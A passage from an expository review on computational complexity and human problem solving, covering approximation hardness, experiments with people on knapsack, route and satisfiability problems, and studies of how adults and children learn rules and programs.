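A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, extends such results to a large family of problems. In a unique game, a player gives each point in a set a colour. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines which colour the other must have. If every rule can be satisfied, the player can easily do so by colouring one point and following the rules from there. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to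 Beat* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that such problems can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation. More exactly, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which a player could satisfy 99 per cent of the rules from games in which nobody could satisfy even 1 per cent.

The consequences are clearest for a problem called Max Cut. Suppose the host invites everyone but holds two parties, and wants to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each person separates half of the pairs on average. The best-known fast algorithm gives each person a direction in a space of many dimensions, with quarrelling people pointing as far apart as possible overall, and then cuts the space in two at random. On average this separates at least 88 per cent as many pairs as the best possible division. Theorists already knew that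 guaranteeing more than about 94 per cent was NP-hard, and the new work lowers that limit to the algorithm's 88 per cent.

The directions come from a technique called semidefinite programming, which computer scientists use for many other problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) explains that if the conjecture is true, finding even a slightly better approximation than the technique provides is NP-hard for a wide range of these problems. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this limits both brains and computers. It concerns only what an algorithm can guarantee, and on many actual networks fast methods come much closer to the best division than 88 per cent.

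How well a fast method can approximate also depends on the structure of the inputs. For the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time algorithms can come within any chosen margin of the shortest route, such as 1 per cent. If the distances are arbitrary numbers that fit no map, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a route less than a thousand times as long as the shortest. So when people do well on small flat maps, they are working on an unusually manageable version of the problem. But polynomial-time algorithms can also come within any chosen margin of the longest route on a flat map, so complexity does not explain why people do so much worse at finding long routes. That supports Chollet's view that people have a bias towards short ones.

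### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these results are about worst cases. If P and NP differ, a proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that every fast method fails on some inputs, but it doesn't show how common those inputs are. Fortnow writes that P and NP could differ even though existing programs "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

Van Rooij's list of intractable theories includes a 1990 result by Stephen Judd, who proved that it is NP-hard to find connection strengths that make a given neural network fit a given set of examples. Yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of connections. Judd's theorem covers every combination of network and examples, including networks with barely enough connections for the task. Engineers can choose much larger networks, which usually makes a good fit far easier to find.

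Van Rooij and her co-authors accept that people might meet only inputs on which their shortcuts work. But they argue that a theory should then specify those inputs, and that someone should check that people meet no others. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that it tends to present tasks that minds can solve, but admit that this is not yet an explanation. To make it one, researchers would have to identify what the solvable tasks have in common, such as a small number of conflicts, and measure how often everyday problems have it.

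## Experiments on how people solve hard computational problems

Complexity theory deals mainly with worst cases, so it does not predict which problems people will find hard in practice. Psychologists and economists have investigated this by giving volunteers small examples of NP-hard problems. If the same mathematical features make very different problems hard for people, they may be using a general method of search. People may instead have a dedicated mechanism for a particular form of problem, such as a map, if they do far better when a problem is presented that way.

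### Three problems in miniature

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack as much value as possible within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. A tent weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $120, while two radios each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth $90. The tent has the highest value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for a radio. The best choice is the two radios, which are worth $180 together.

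For four towns at the corners of a square with 1-kilometre sides, the travelling salesperson problem has three possible round trips. The shortest follows the edge of the square and is 4 kilometres long, while the other two use both diagonals and are about 4.8 kilometres.

Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true-or-false choices meets a list of conditions. Suppose that at least one of Ann and Ben must come to dinner, at least one must stay away, and Ann will come only if Ben does. Inviting Ben alone meets all three conditions. If Ben also refuses to come without Ann, there is no solution.

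### Packing a knapsack

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave eight knapsack problems to 20 people aged 18 to 30. Each person tried every problem twice, with four minutes per attempt, and earned more for packing more value. Participants found the best combination in only 37.4 per cent of attempts, but on average they packed 97.4 per cent of the best possible value. Adding random items until nothing else fitted would have achieved 85.3 per cent. People's performance therefore looks much worse when measured by how often they found the best combination than by how much value they packed.

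To measure how much search each problem needs, Murawski and Bossaerts used an algorithm called Sahni-*k*. When *k* is 0, it packs the items with the most value per kilogram first (the greedy rule). When *k* is 1, it starts with each item in turn and fills the remaining space by the greedy rule. When *k* is 2, it starts with each pair of items instead. The greedy rule packs the tent, but starting with one radio leads the algorithm to add the other, so the tent problem needs a *k* of 1. With ten items, there are 10 single items to try, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

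People succeeded less often on problems that needed a higher *k*, as an earlier study of 124 people had also found using the same problems. Success rates for individual problems ranged from 2.7 to 74.4 per cent. Participants tended to start with the greedy rule and then look for improvements, and those who swapped several items at once did better on high-*k* problems. Participants tried only about 14 combinations per attempt, out of an average of 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack. Random guessing at that rate would have found the best combination about 10 per cent of the time.

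This looks like a general search method, since starting with the greedy rule and then making swaps isn't specific to knapsacks. But participants seldom removed a wrong item they had packed early on, and 31.2 per cent of those who found the best combination on their first attempt missed it on their second. Most of them apparently hadn't realised they had found it.

Difficulty with arithmetic may also have contributed to the failures. The greedy rule requires dividing values by weights, and people did worse when values and weights were closely correlated, which makes the ratios hard to tell apart. With only eight problems, Murawski and Bossaerts could not separate the effect of this arithmetic from the effect of the search.

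### Making a problem harder without making it larger

A knapsack problem can become harder even if the number of items stays the same. Suppose a knapsack can carry 40 to 45 per cent of the items' total weight, and the question is whether it can hold a given share of their total value. If the target is 35 to 40 per cent, almost any sensible packing will reach it. A target of 85 to 90 per cent is almost certainly impossible. At 60 to 65 per cent, the answer depends on the particular items, and computer algorithms take longest to find it.

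Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested whether this kind of hardness affects people in all three problems. They recruited 47 people aged 18 to 35; 24 solved satisfiability problems and 23 solved travelling salesperson problems. They compared the results with those from an earlier experiment in which other people had solved knapsack problems. Every question had a yes-or-no answer.

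For the route problems, the researchers scattered 20 cities over a square 1,000 units wide and asked whether there was a route no longer than a given limit. The answer was usually yes when the limit was about 4,430 units and usually no when it was about 3,180. Problems with limits near 3,800 were hard, since about half of all random maps have a route that short. The satisfiability problems were presented as light bulbs with switches. Each had five variables and 10, 24 or 35 conditions, and those with 24 were the hard ones.

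| | Knapsack | Travelling salesperson | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per person | 72 | 72 | 64 |
| Size of each problem | 6 items | 20 cities | 5 variables |
| Time limit | 25 seconds | 40 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Mean accuracy | 83% | 85% | 87% |
| Effect of hardness on the log-odds of a correct answer | −1.33 | −2.10 | −1.58 |
| The same effect as a division of the odds | by 3.8 | by 8.2 | by 4.9 |

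For example, someone who got 95 per cent of the easy questions right would have odds of 19 to 1 of answering one correctly. Dividing those odds by the factors in the last row gives the person's accuracy on hard questions, which is about 83 per cent for knapsacks, 70 per cent for routes and 80 per cent for satisfiability. People spent about 5 seconds longer on hard route problems and 16 seconds longer on hard satisfiability problems, but still made more mistakes.

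A more exact measure is the gap between the target and the best achievable result. In the tent example, it is harder to tell whether the knapsack can hold $175 or $185 worth of items than whether it can hold $100 or $280. The gap explained 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy across route problems and 47 per cent across knapsack problems. It explained only 17 per cent across satisfiability problems, because the gap is zero for every one that has a solution.

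Franco and colleagues found the similarity between the three problems surprising, because one is visual, one arithmetical and one logical. They concluded that part of the difficulty comes from the problem itself, whatever method or device is used to solve it. This conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people use one general method for all three. Someone with a dedicated sense for the length of the shortest route, accurate to within 10 per cent, would also make most of their mistakes when the limit was close to that length. Three separate mechanisms, each with some error, could therefore produce much the same results as a single general search.

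Brain imaging offers more direct evidence about mechanisms. For *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (2024), Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski scanned 20 people while each judged 56 knapsack problems. Mean accuracy was 78 per cent, and the odds of a correct answer on hard problems were a third of those on easier ones. Towards the end of the 22 seconds allowed for solving, hard problems caused more activity in parts of the multiple-demand system, a network of brain regions that responds to many kinds of difficult task.

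The activity in this network suggests that people solve knapsack problems with domain-general machinery. However, the experiment included only knapsack problems, so it could not show whether people use the same regions to solve route problems and logic puzzles. The network also responded later than the researchers had predicted. When they combined their data with those of an earlier experiment, they found that working memory and other basic abilities were only weakly related to performance. This is hard to reconcile with Murawski and Bossaerts's suggestion that limited working memory hinders performance.

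### Drawing short routes by eye

The similar accuracies in the table do not mean people are equally good at the three problems, because the experimenters had used pilot tests to choose sizes for the route and satisfiability problems that were neither too easy nor too hard. Five variables have 32 possible settings and six items have 64 possible subsets, but 20 cities allow about 6×10^16 round trips. The route problem had to have vastly more possibilities before people found it about as difficult as the other two.

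Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people are good at drawing short routes. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues asked 40 people to draw round trips through sets of 10 to 120 points, with no time limit. On maps with more than 70 points, the routes were about 11 per cent longer than the best a computer could find. Drawing time grew roughly linearly with the number of points, from about 23 seconds for 10 points to three and a half minutes for 120, while the number of possible round trips grew from 181,440 to about 10^196. A formula based on the square of the number of points fitted the times far less well.

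People rarely find the shortest route through a large map, so their linear solution times don't show that they solve an NP-hard problem in linear time. Any method that spends a fixed amount of time on each point takes linear time, however many routes exist. Dry and colleagues argued that the times ruled out several standard algorithms, whose number of steps grows faster than the number of points. But those step counts assume a computer that does one thing at a time. For example, a program that always goes to the nearest unvisited point has to compare all the remaining points at every step, while a person may see the nearest one at a glance.

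*Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment so far. It analyses 20.8 million routes that 1,107 people drew in an online game in China. On average, the routes were 6.2 per cent longer than the shortest possible route for 10 cities and 11 per cent longer for 24. Average times rose from 3.5 to 8.7 seconds, and people spent the most time on the first city, presumably planning. The best route that anyone drew for each map was on average no more than 0.3 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

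These players worked very quickly. Dry and colleagues' volunteers would have taken about 47 seconds on a map with 24 points, according to the formula that best fits their times. The game allowed two seconds per city and gave prizes for the number of rounds completed, not for short routes, so players might have done better with different incentives. But they also had an unusual amount of practice. The average player drew nearly 19,000 routes, although the game gave no feedback on their length.

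Several experiments suggest that people judge routes partly by their shape. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, found that people rated a route more highly as a "good figure" the closer it was to the shortest. Another clue is that people rarely draw routes that cross themselves. MacGregor (2017), in *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, cites a review in which only 6 per cent of the 1,826 routes people drew crossed themselves.

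The shortest route on a flat map never crosses itself, so avoiding crossings is sensible, but it can mislead people. MacGregor showed 20 people pairs of routes through the same points, with lengths differing by less than 2 per cent. When only one route in a pair had a crossing, people judged it the longer one 66 per cent of the time, although it was nearly always slightly shorter. As with the knapsack, people can find a good solution but cannot reliably tell whether a better one exists.

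A preference for good shapes might come from a dedicated visual mechanism or from general search using visual clues. In *Human performance on visually presented Traveling Salesman problems*, Vickers, Butavicius and colleagues (2001) describe a proposal, based on earlier studies, that the visual system innately tends to perceive optimal structure. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space of the Computationally Intractable Traveling Salesman*, Acuña and Parada (2010) instead suggest that few maps are truly hard and that people selectively improve the parts of a route most likely to be wrong. They tested 28 people on 28 maps and told them how long their routes were.

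### Routes without a helpful picture

One way to test for a visual mechanism is to replace the map with a table of distances. N. I. Polivanova compared the two formats in 1974, according to Zaborski's *Visual and cognitive aspects of transport problems* (2020). Nearly 50 years later, Franco and colleagues still called the effect of presentation an open question. They conjectured that a different format might change how well people do overall, but not which problems they find harder.

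Even a large drop in performance with a table would be difficult to interpret. Twenty cities have 190 distances between them, far more than anyone can keep in mind, and a table doesn't show which cities form a cluster or whether a route crosses itself. As with mental multiplication, people might fail only because their memory is limited. The knapsack experiments don't settle the matter either, because Murawski and Bossaerts showed weights and values as numbers but also drew heavier items larger and more valuable ones bluer.

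Another approach keeps the points in view but changes how the distances between them are counted. Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019), in *Investigating the role of the visual system in solving the traveling salesperson*, gave 91 students 30 maps with 50 cities each. In one group, half of the cities were red and half blue, and travel between two colours counted as twice the distance on the screen. A detour can then be shorter than the direct route. If a red city and a blue city are 10 units apart, the direct route counts as 20 units. Going through another red city on the way, 1 unit from the blue one, counts as 9 + 2 = 11.

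With the penalty included, the students' routes were 20.7 per cent above the lowest possible total, compared with 12.6 per cent on ordinary maps. Another group saw the same coloured maps without the penalty and did as well as people with ordinary maps, so the colours alone did not distract people. The new rule can be stated in one sentence, so the worse results suggest that people have a bias towards ordinary distances. As in Chollet's example of finding the longest route, seeing all the points was not enough for people to perform at their best.

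Sajedinia and colleagues attribute the difference to a visual system that evolved in a world of ordinary distances. They tested a computer model of such a system, which ignored colour. Its error was 14.2 per cent on ordinary maps, close to the students' error, but rose to 34.5 per cent under the new rule. The students did much better than the model under that rule, so they must have had some way of taking colour into account that the model lacked. Their larger error under the new rule might have a simpler explanation than evolution, since they had a lifetime of practice with ordinary distances and the new rule gave them more to keep track of.

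Some people can overcome the difficulty. In a May 2026 conference talk, *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes in solving Euclidean and non-metric traveling salesperson*, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues reported errors between 3 and 32 per cent with the same rule and number of cities. Several participants changed colour only twice, visiting all the cities of one colour before the other, while one changed 22 times on average. An error of 3 per cent is well below the 12.6 per cent that the earlier students averaged on ordinary maps. If there is a dedicated visual mechanism, people can evidently supplement it with deliberate reasoning.

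Smaller changes to the problem seem to harm performance less. Walwyn and Navarro (2010), in *Minimal paths in the city block*, found that people still chose near-optimal routes when distances followed a street grid, so that they had to add the horizontal and vertical parts. Blaser and Wilber (2013), in *A comparison of human performance in figural and navigational versions*, found no overall difference in performance between a pen-and-paper version and one the size of a room. The skill therefore does not depend on straight-line distances or a view from above, but both experiments still arranged the points in space.

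The network that Yan and colleagues trained on route problems complicates the case for a visual mechanism. It received the cities as pairs of numbers and had no part designed for vision. They trained it on 75,000 maps, first on the shortest routes and then by rewarding it for short routes of its own. For each new map, it generated 100 routes and kept the shortest. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, its routes scored 0.600 for similarity to people's routes, compared with 0.547 for other people's routes and 0.447 for always going to the nearest city.

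This shows that a combination of learning and search can produce human-like routes without a visual system. It is only weak evidence that people do the same, because the shortest routes scored 0.592, almost as high as the network's routes. People also don't grow up seeing thousands of perfect routes. Yan and colleagues suggest people might learn what good routes look like from small problems, where the best route is easier to find.

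### Small problems and few kinds of people

A patient person can check every possibility on paper when a problem has only six items or five variables. Everyday choices can involve far more options, and a typical American supermarket sells more than 40,000 different goods (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018, *Uncertainty and computational complexity*). People may handle such numbers by ignoring most of the options, a strategy that small laboratory problems barely test.

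Most of the laboratory volunteers were students or other young adults. Players of the Chinese game were older, averaging 35.5 years, but they all used smartphones and had chosen to play. Nearly all the participants had probably grown up with maps, numbers and written instructions. To find out whether the skill at drawing routes is innate, researchers would need to test young children and people who have never used maps, and compare how well they draw routes with how well they solve equally hard problems of other kinds.

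## Experiments on which rules and programs people can learn

The experiments on knapsacks and routes used three kinds of problem, and the experimenters explained each one in advance. A broader test of human generality would draw rules from the whole space of computations, show people examples, and record which rules they could work out. No one has run quite that test, but psychologists have tested every type of rule in a few small spaces and hundreds of short programs in a much larger one. People usually learn short rules more easily than long ones, as a general-purpose learner would. The exceptions are more informative about specialisation, but which results count as exceptions depends on how length is measured.

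### Six types of rule

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published an experiment in which people learned to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects had three features with two values each, so every rule was a Boolean function on three bits that is true for exactly four of the eight possible inputs. There are 70 such functions, but many differ only in which feature has which role. "Squares" and "large objects", for example, both depend on a single feature. Ignoring these differences leaves six types.

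Shepard and his colleagues tested six people. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated the experiment with 120 students, each of whom learned two of the six types. The objects were squares or triangles, large or small, with solid or dotted lines inside. Students assigned one object at a time to a group and saw the right answer after each choice, until they had given 32 correct answers in a row or completed 400 trials.

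*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) explained why some types are harder to learn than others. It measured each rule by the length of its shortest logical formula, counting every mention of a feature. For instance, the shortest formula for Type II in the table is "(square and solid) or (triangle and dotted)", which has a length of four.

| Type | Example of a rule for the first group | Functions of this type | Length according to Feldman | Shortest possible length | Average errors per student |
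|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| II | Solid squares and dotted triangles | 6 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| III | Large squares, and small objects with solid lines | 24 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| IV | At least two of: square, large, solid | 8 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| V | Squares, but the small solid square swaps places with the small solid triangle | 24 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| VI | An odd number of: square, large, solid | 2 | 10 | 10 | 57 |

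The differences in errors between types III, IV and V are too small to be reliable, so Feldman's lengths match the students' results exactly. But two of his lengths are too high, because his method of shortening formulas did not always find the shortest one. Type III can be written as "(large and square) or (small and solid)", which has a length of four. By Feldman's own measure, types II and III should therefore be equally hard, yet students made nearly twice as many errors on type III. *Pigeon category learning* (2019) also treats type II as an exception, noting that structural complexity alone cannot explain how well people do on it.

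Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn type II quickly because they can ignore one feature, in this case size, whereas types III to V require attention to all three. But type II becomes harder than types III to V if the objects differ in features that people find hard to separate, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. The rules are logically the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how people perceive the objects.

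Feldman's own experiment covered 41 types of rule with three or four features. He asked 215 people to learn invented species of amoeba from a screen that showed every member and non-member. Accuracy fell as the formula for the rule became longer. Formula length and whether the species was the smaller or the larger group together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. He concluded that difficulty reflects mathematical complexity "rather than some idiosyncratic and uniquely human bias".

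That conclusion is too strong for these results. Swapping the labels "member" and "non-member" leaves the length of the formula unchanged, yet people did better when the members were the smaller group. The half of the variation that formula length does not explain could reflect other biases as well as chance, and Feldman acknowledged that unknown strategies probably influenced the results, especially when there were four features. Chater (2000) asked in a commentary on the experiment, *The logic of human learning*, how far the result would extend beyond Boolean rules.

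### Remembering sequences of tones

The same idea works for some sequences. A string of 16 high and low tones holds as much information as the answer table of a Boolean function on four bits. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) played people ten such strings repeatedly and asked them to notice when one tone was occasionally changed. Planton and colleagues predicted how hard each string would be using a small language with instructions for staying on the same tone, changing to the other one and repeating a group of instructions. A repeated group can contain other repeated groups.

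The length of a string's shortest description in this language predicted a combined score for speed and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. For example, listeners did about equally well on the four strings that alternate in blocks of one, two, four or eight tones, which all have the same description length. They noticed only 41 per cent of the changes in the most complex string. The correlation fell to 0.63 for strings of 12 tones. It disappeared for strings of six, apart from the string with six identical tones, probably because six tones fit in working memory without compression.

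Planton and colleagues also tested an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, based on how often small, randomly chosen Turing machines produce a given string. By that estimate, every string of 12 tones is more complex than every string of six, but people found AAAAAABBBBBB about as easy as ABAAAB. A language suited to rhythm predicted their memory better than this more neutral measure, which suggests people have a bias towards repetition.

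Listeners also seem to miss some short descriptions. The string ABBAAB is a tone pair played three times, with the order reversed each time: AB, BA, AB. People apparently group identical neighbours first and hear A, BB, AA, B, which takes longer to describe. When Planton and colleagues excluded descriptions that split such groups, their predictions improved. They had chosen the strings of 12 and 16 tones by hand, which might have favoured their language. But their language also beat the other measures on the shorter strings, where they used all 32 six-tone patterns and all 35 eight-tone patterns with four of each tone.

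### Learning 250 programs

Boolean functions and tone strings have a fixed size, while a program can handle inputs of any length. For *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 programs that turn one list of numbers into another. They used a Turing-complete language but chose programs they thought people could learn.

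Each participant tried ten programs, with 11 trials per program. In each trial, the participant saw a list of up to 15 numbers, typed the list they thought the program would produce, and then saw the correct answer. All earlier examples stayed on the screen, so people did not have to memorise them. An answer counted as correct only if every number was right. About 16 people attempted each program, and they earned one cent per correct answer on top of a fixed fee.

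Rule and colleagues analysed 100 of the programs in detail. People gave the correct list in 52 per cent of trials on average, ranging from 4 to 87 per cent across programs. For just over half of the programs, at least half of the people learned the rule within eight trials, meaning they made no mistakes after that. For 99 per cent of the programs, at least one person learned the rule within eight trials, but everyone did so for only 2 per cent.

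One of the easiest programs repeats every number, so [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. Nearly everyone worked it out within three examples. Accuracy was also well above 50 per cent for adding up a list, reversing it and finding its largest number. About half of the participants never learned a program that outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. It turns [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] into [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1].

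The most difficult program used the first two numbers to pick out part of the remaining list. Given [2, 4, 9, 5, 7, 1, 8], such a rule might take the second to fourth of the remaining five numbers and return [5, 7, 1]. People got only 4.2 per cent of trials right. The description of this rule is no longer than that of the rule with the fixed 4, which about half of the participants learned. Perhaps people expect a rule to operate on the numbers in a list, and it may not occur to them that some of the numbers are instructions.

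Programming experience made little difference to accuracy, which was 49 per cent among people who reported none and 53 per cent among those with substantial experience. Rule and colleagues excluded 106 of their 498 volunteers, some for giving fewer than ten correct answers, which could have inflated accuracy. However, accuracy was higher when they repeated the experiment with better-paid volunteers and excluded only one.

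The average of 52 per cent does not show what share of all programs people can learn, because the researchers had picked learnable ones. But the list contains many arbitrary operations with no obvious connection to survival, so Goldfeder and colleagues would have to count rearranging lists of numbers among the tasks that people evolved to address.

### How people might find the right program

People cannot be finding these programs by trying every possibility in turn. Rule and colleagues built a computer model that stores the examples and then revises what it has stored using a few broad operations. For the doubling program, one operation breaks an example into steps. The result for [1, 3, 9, 7] is 1, 1 followed by the result for [3, 9, 7], which is 3, 3 followed by the result for [9, 7]. Another operation compares the steps and replaces whatever differs with a variable. The resulting program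 works for any list. It writes the first number twice and then does the same with the rest.

With 5,000 search steps per trial, the new model learned at about the same rate as people. An older type of model, which changes programs piece by piece without the new model's operations, matched people with 500,000 steps but fell far behind with 5,000. Half of the human answers took less than 15 seconds. If a mental step takes half a second or more, even a slow answer allows time for at most about 60 steps, but the new model stayed within the range of human performance with as few as 20 steps.

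The model failed completely on 12 programs, including those that reverse a list, add up its numbers or find the largest one. All 12 repeat a step, and the model could discover only a limited kind of repetition. People therefore have ways of building programs that the model lacks, and its success does not show that people use the same operations.

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, replaced the hand-written operations with a large language model, which suggests rules in English and writes a Python program for each. A separate procedure runs the programs, favours rules that fit the examples and have short English descriptions, and prompts the language model for revisions as new examples arrive. Limited to five suggestions, this system predicted people's accuracy on all 250 programs far better than the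 2024 model did with 500,000 steps.

This makes it plausible that people consider only a few good guesses that experience brings to mind. But the language model learned from human writing, and English has ready-made words for operations that people find useful, such as "reverse" and "largest". A preference for short English descriptions is therefore partly a preference for whatever people already find natural.

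Piriyakulkij and colleagues also modelled an experiment on number categories, in which people's conclusions depended on the order of the examples. People who started with 30, 31 and 33 inferred a category such as "numbers around 30" and tended to keep it even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. When 31 came near the end, people settled on multiples of three and disregarded 31. Both orders used the same seven numbers, so the complexity of the rules cannot explain the difference.

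### Children from two cultures

Rule and colleagues' participants were adults who had grown up with numbers and written lists, and schooling might have taught them how to look for rules. For *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) tested 141 children aged 3 to 13. Some lived in California, but most were Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon who live mainly by hunting, fishing, gathering and farming. Many Tsimane' adults have had little or no schooling.

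In the first experiment, 97 children watched someone sort coloured balls into bins by a rule, such as one red ball on the left and then two blue balls on the right. After four steps, the children continued the sorting for about 50 seconds without feedback. They reproduced features of the pattern, such as the alternation of colours, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent. Tsimane' and American children did not differ significantly in accuracy.

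Pitt and colleagues tested whether the children followed rules by hiding one move in a child's sequence and trying to predict it from the others. A model that searched for short programs was right about 90 per cent of the time for children who had not yet mastered counting. It predicted the moves of 95 of the 97 children better than models that only recorded how often moves occurred or followed one another. The group included 21 children who had never been to school. The simpler models were a weak comparison, though, because one short sequence gives them very little data.

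In a harder task, another 43 Tsimane' children saw patterns such as ABBA or ABBCCC in coloured shapes and had to make a "sibling" of each from different shapes, sometimes with an additional shape or more spaces to fill. Copying was impossible, yet 45 per cent of the answers exactly matched a pattern the researchers had defined as correct. The children did better than chance in 17 of the 18 combinations of pattern and task. In the other, they often turned ABBA into an alternating pattern, perhaps because they had just worked on one or because they prefer alternation.

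Pitt and colleagues infer that children have a domain-general mechanism for discovering rules, since sorting balls into bins is unlikely to have shaped human evolution. They accept that children might have used a mechanism for learning grammar, but argue that a mechanism which also works on balls and blocks is not specific to language. This is reasonable evidence that the mind does not consist only of dedicated mechanisms. It is weaker evidence about the limits of the general mechanism, because the patterns were all short, and most were repeated, mirrored or neatly grouped.

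In *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023), 54 children, with an average age of about nine, and 50 adults tried to discover hidden causal rules by running their own tests. The children proposed substantially more complex rules than the adults, so a preference for simple rules may grow stronger with age.

Children can also invent procedures without seeing an example. In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, Yang, Thompson and Kidd asked children to arrange cartoon bunnies by height while a wall hid everything but their feet. Clicking on two bunnies made them swap places only if they were in the wrong order. According to PsyPost's *Your child's mess might be a sign of sophisticated algorithmic thinking*, the 123 children were aged 4 to 10, and between them they discovered at least two sorting methods that computer scientists use.

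### Tasks generated at random

In all these experiments, researchers chose tasks they expected some people to master. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) instead had a computer generate the tasks at random. They used a simplified version of the test that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence would require.

Each task was a small world of three to nine cells with random connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, kept repeating a random pattern of moves, leaving rewards and penalties behind. The player could see the whole world but had to work out which character was which and where they would go next. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player who moved at random would average zero.

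Twenty staff and doctoral students from a university department each played seven worlds, with 350 moves in total. Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a running estimate of the reward each move brings in each situation, played the same worlds. People scored 0.237 on average and the program 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). With so few participants, the true difference could be anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a program lead of about 0.09. Both scored lower when the characters' patterns were harder to compress.

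If the test was fair, this result supports LeCun's side, since people did no better than a simple algorithm, Q-learning, on tasks that nobody had chosen to suit them. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted their own test. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought a fair test should have placed people well above it. This reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes what the test was supposed to find out.

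The researchers' other reasons are better. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and the method that generated the worlds was not Turing-complete, so the tasks covered much less than the theory requires. The researchers had also tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on worlds of the same kind and kept the best, so the program was already specialised for the test. People had no such preparation, and they could not forget one world before starting the next.

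Insa-Cabrera and colleagues objected most to how the tasks were weighted. Random generation with a preference for simplicity mostly yields trivial patterns, and it leaves out social skills and building on earlier knowledge. They wanted future tests to give more weight to tasks that require these abilities. LeCun could answer that this would bring back the tasks people happen to be good at. The choice of weights can therefore determine the result.

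### Short but hard, long but easy

A more direct way to look for a learning bias is to find tasks whose difficulty does not match their simplicity. At least four tasks qualify:

| Task | Length of the description | How people do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a string of 20 bits has an odd number of 1s | One line | Easy if someone states the rule, very hard to discover from examples |
| Predict a simple pseudo-random number generator | One line | The numbers seem to have no pattern |
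| Return the part of a list that its first two numbers specify | One sentence | 4.2 per cent correct |
| Recognise a friend's face from any angle and in any light | A program with a million or more learned numbers | Almost effortless |

The first task, known as parity, is type VI with more features. Changing any single bit reverses the answer, so a rule that ignores even one of the 20 bits is right exactly half the time. A learner who has nearly found the rule therefore does no better than one who is guessing. Parity is harder for people than its length predicts, but a bias against it is not specifically human. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, cite earlier work in which very few of the possible settings of some simple neural networks computed parity.

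A pseudo-random number generator is a short program whose output looks random. For example, starting with 7 and repeatedly multiplying by 5, adding 3 and taking the remainder after division by 16 gives 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on. Most people would probably see no rule in this sequence. A program that tries all 256 rules of the same form, with different numbers in place of 5 and 3, can find the right one from the first three numbers. However, the programmer has supplied the form of the rule, and a person with the same hint could also find the answer on paper. Cryptographers design their generators so that no feasible method can predict them, so people's failure to predict those would not show a limit specific to humans.

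Face recognition is the opposite case, an easy task that seems to need a long program, but the evidence about its description length is weaker. Writing a rule down proves that it is short, but no general method can prove that a task has no short program, so the size of existing face-recognition software sets only an upper limit. People also already have most of the necessary program before they meet a new friend, and the new face adds only a little to it. The ease of the task suggests that people start with a lot of knowledge about faces, whatever its origin.

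To measure the bias, researchers could choose a description language without looking at human results, use it to predict the difficulty of many tasks, and record how much harder or easier people find each task than predicted. People would find parity harder than predicted and faces easier. These gaps would describe the bias, once the researchers had allowed for differences in memory, time and previous experience.

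The choice of language can hide departures from a preference for simplicity. If "is this my friend's face?" is a single instruction, recognising the friend takes one of the shortest programs in the language. The ease of recognising the friend then looks like a preference for simplicity, although the bias is still there in the choice of instructions. Kolmogorov proved that the length of the shortest program for a task differs between any two languages by at most a fixed amount, but this does not help much, because that amount can be larger than the length of the rules in these experiments.

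Carcassi and Szymanik compared 358 sets of logical operators as languages for expressing all 65,536 Boolean functions on four bits. Some sets include an operator for "exactly one of these is true", which shortens the expression for parity. In the other sets, that operator has to be built from other operators. With only "not both", for example, stating that exactly one of two features is present takes six mentions of the features in total.

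Among the six types of rule, such an operator shortens type II from four mentions to two, which would explain why people find type II easier than type III. But it also shortens type VI from ten mentions to three, which would make type VI simpler than type III, even though students made by far the most errors on type VI. One could get a perfect fit by allowing the operator for two features and forbidding it for three, but that restriction would just describe the human bias.

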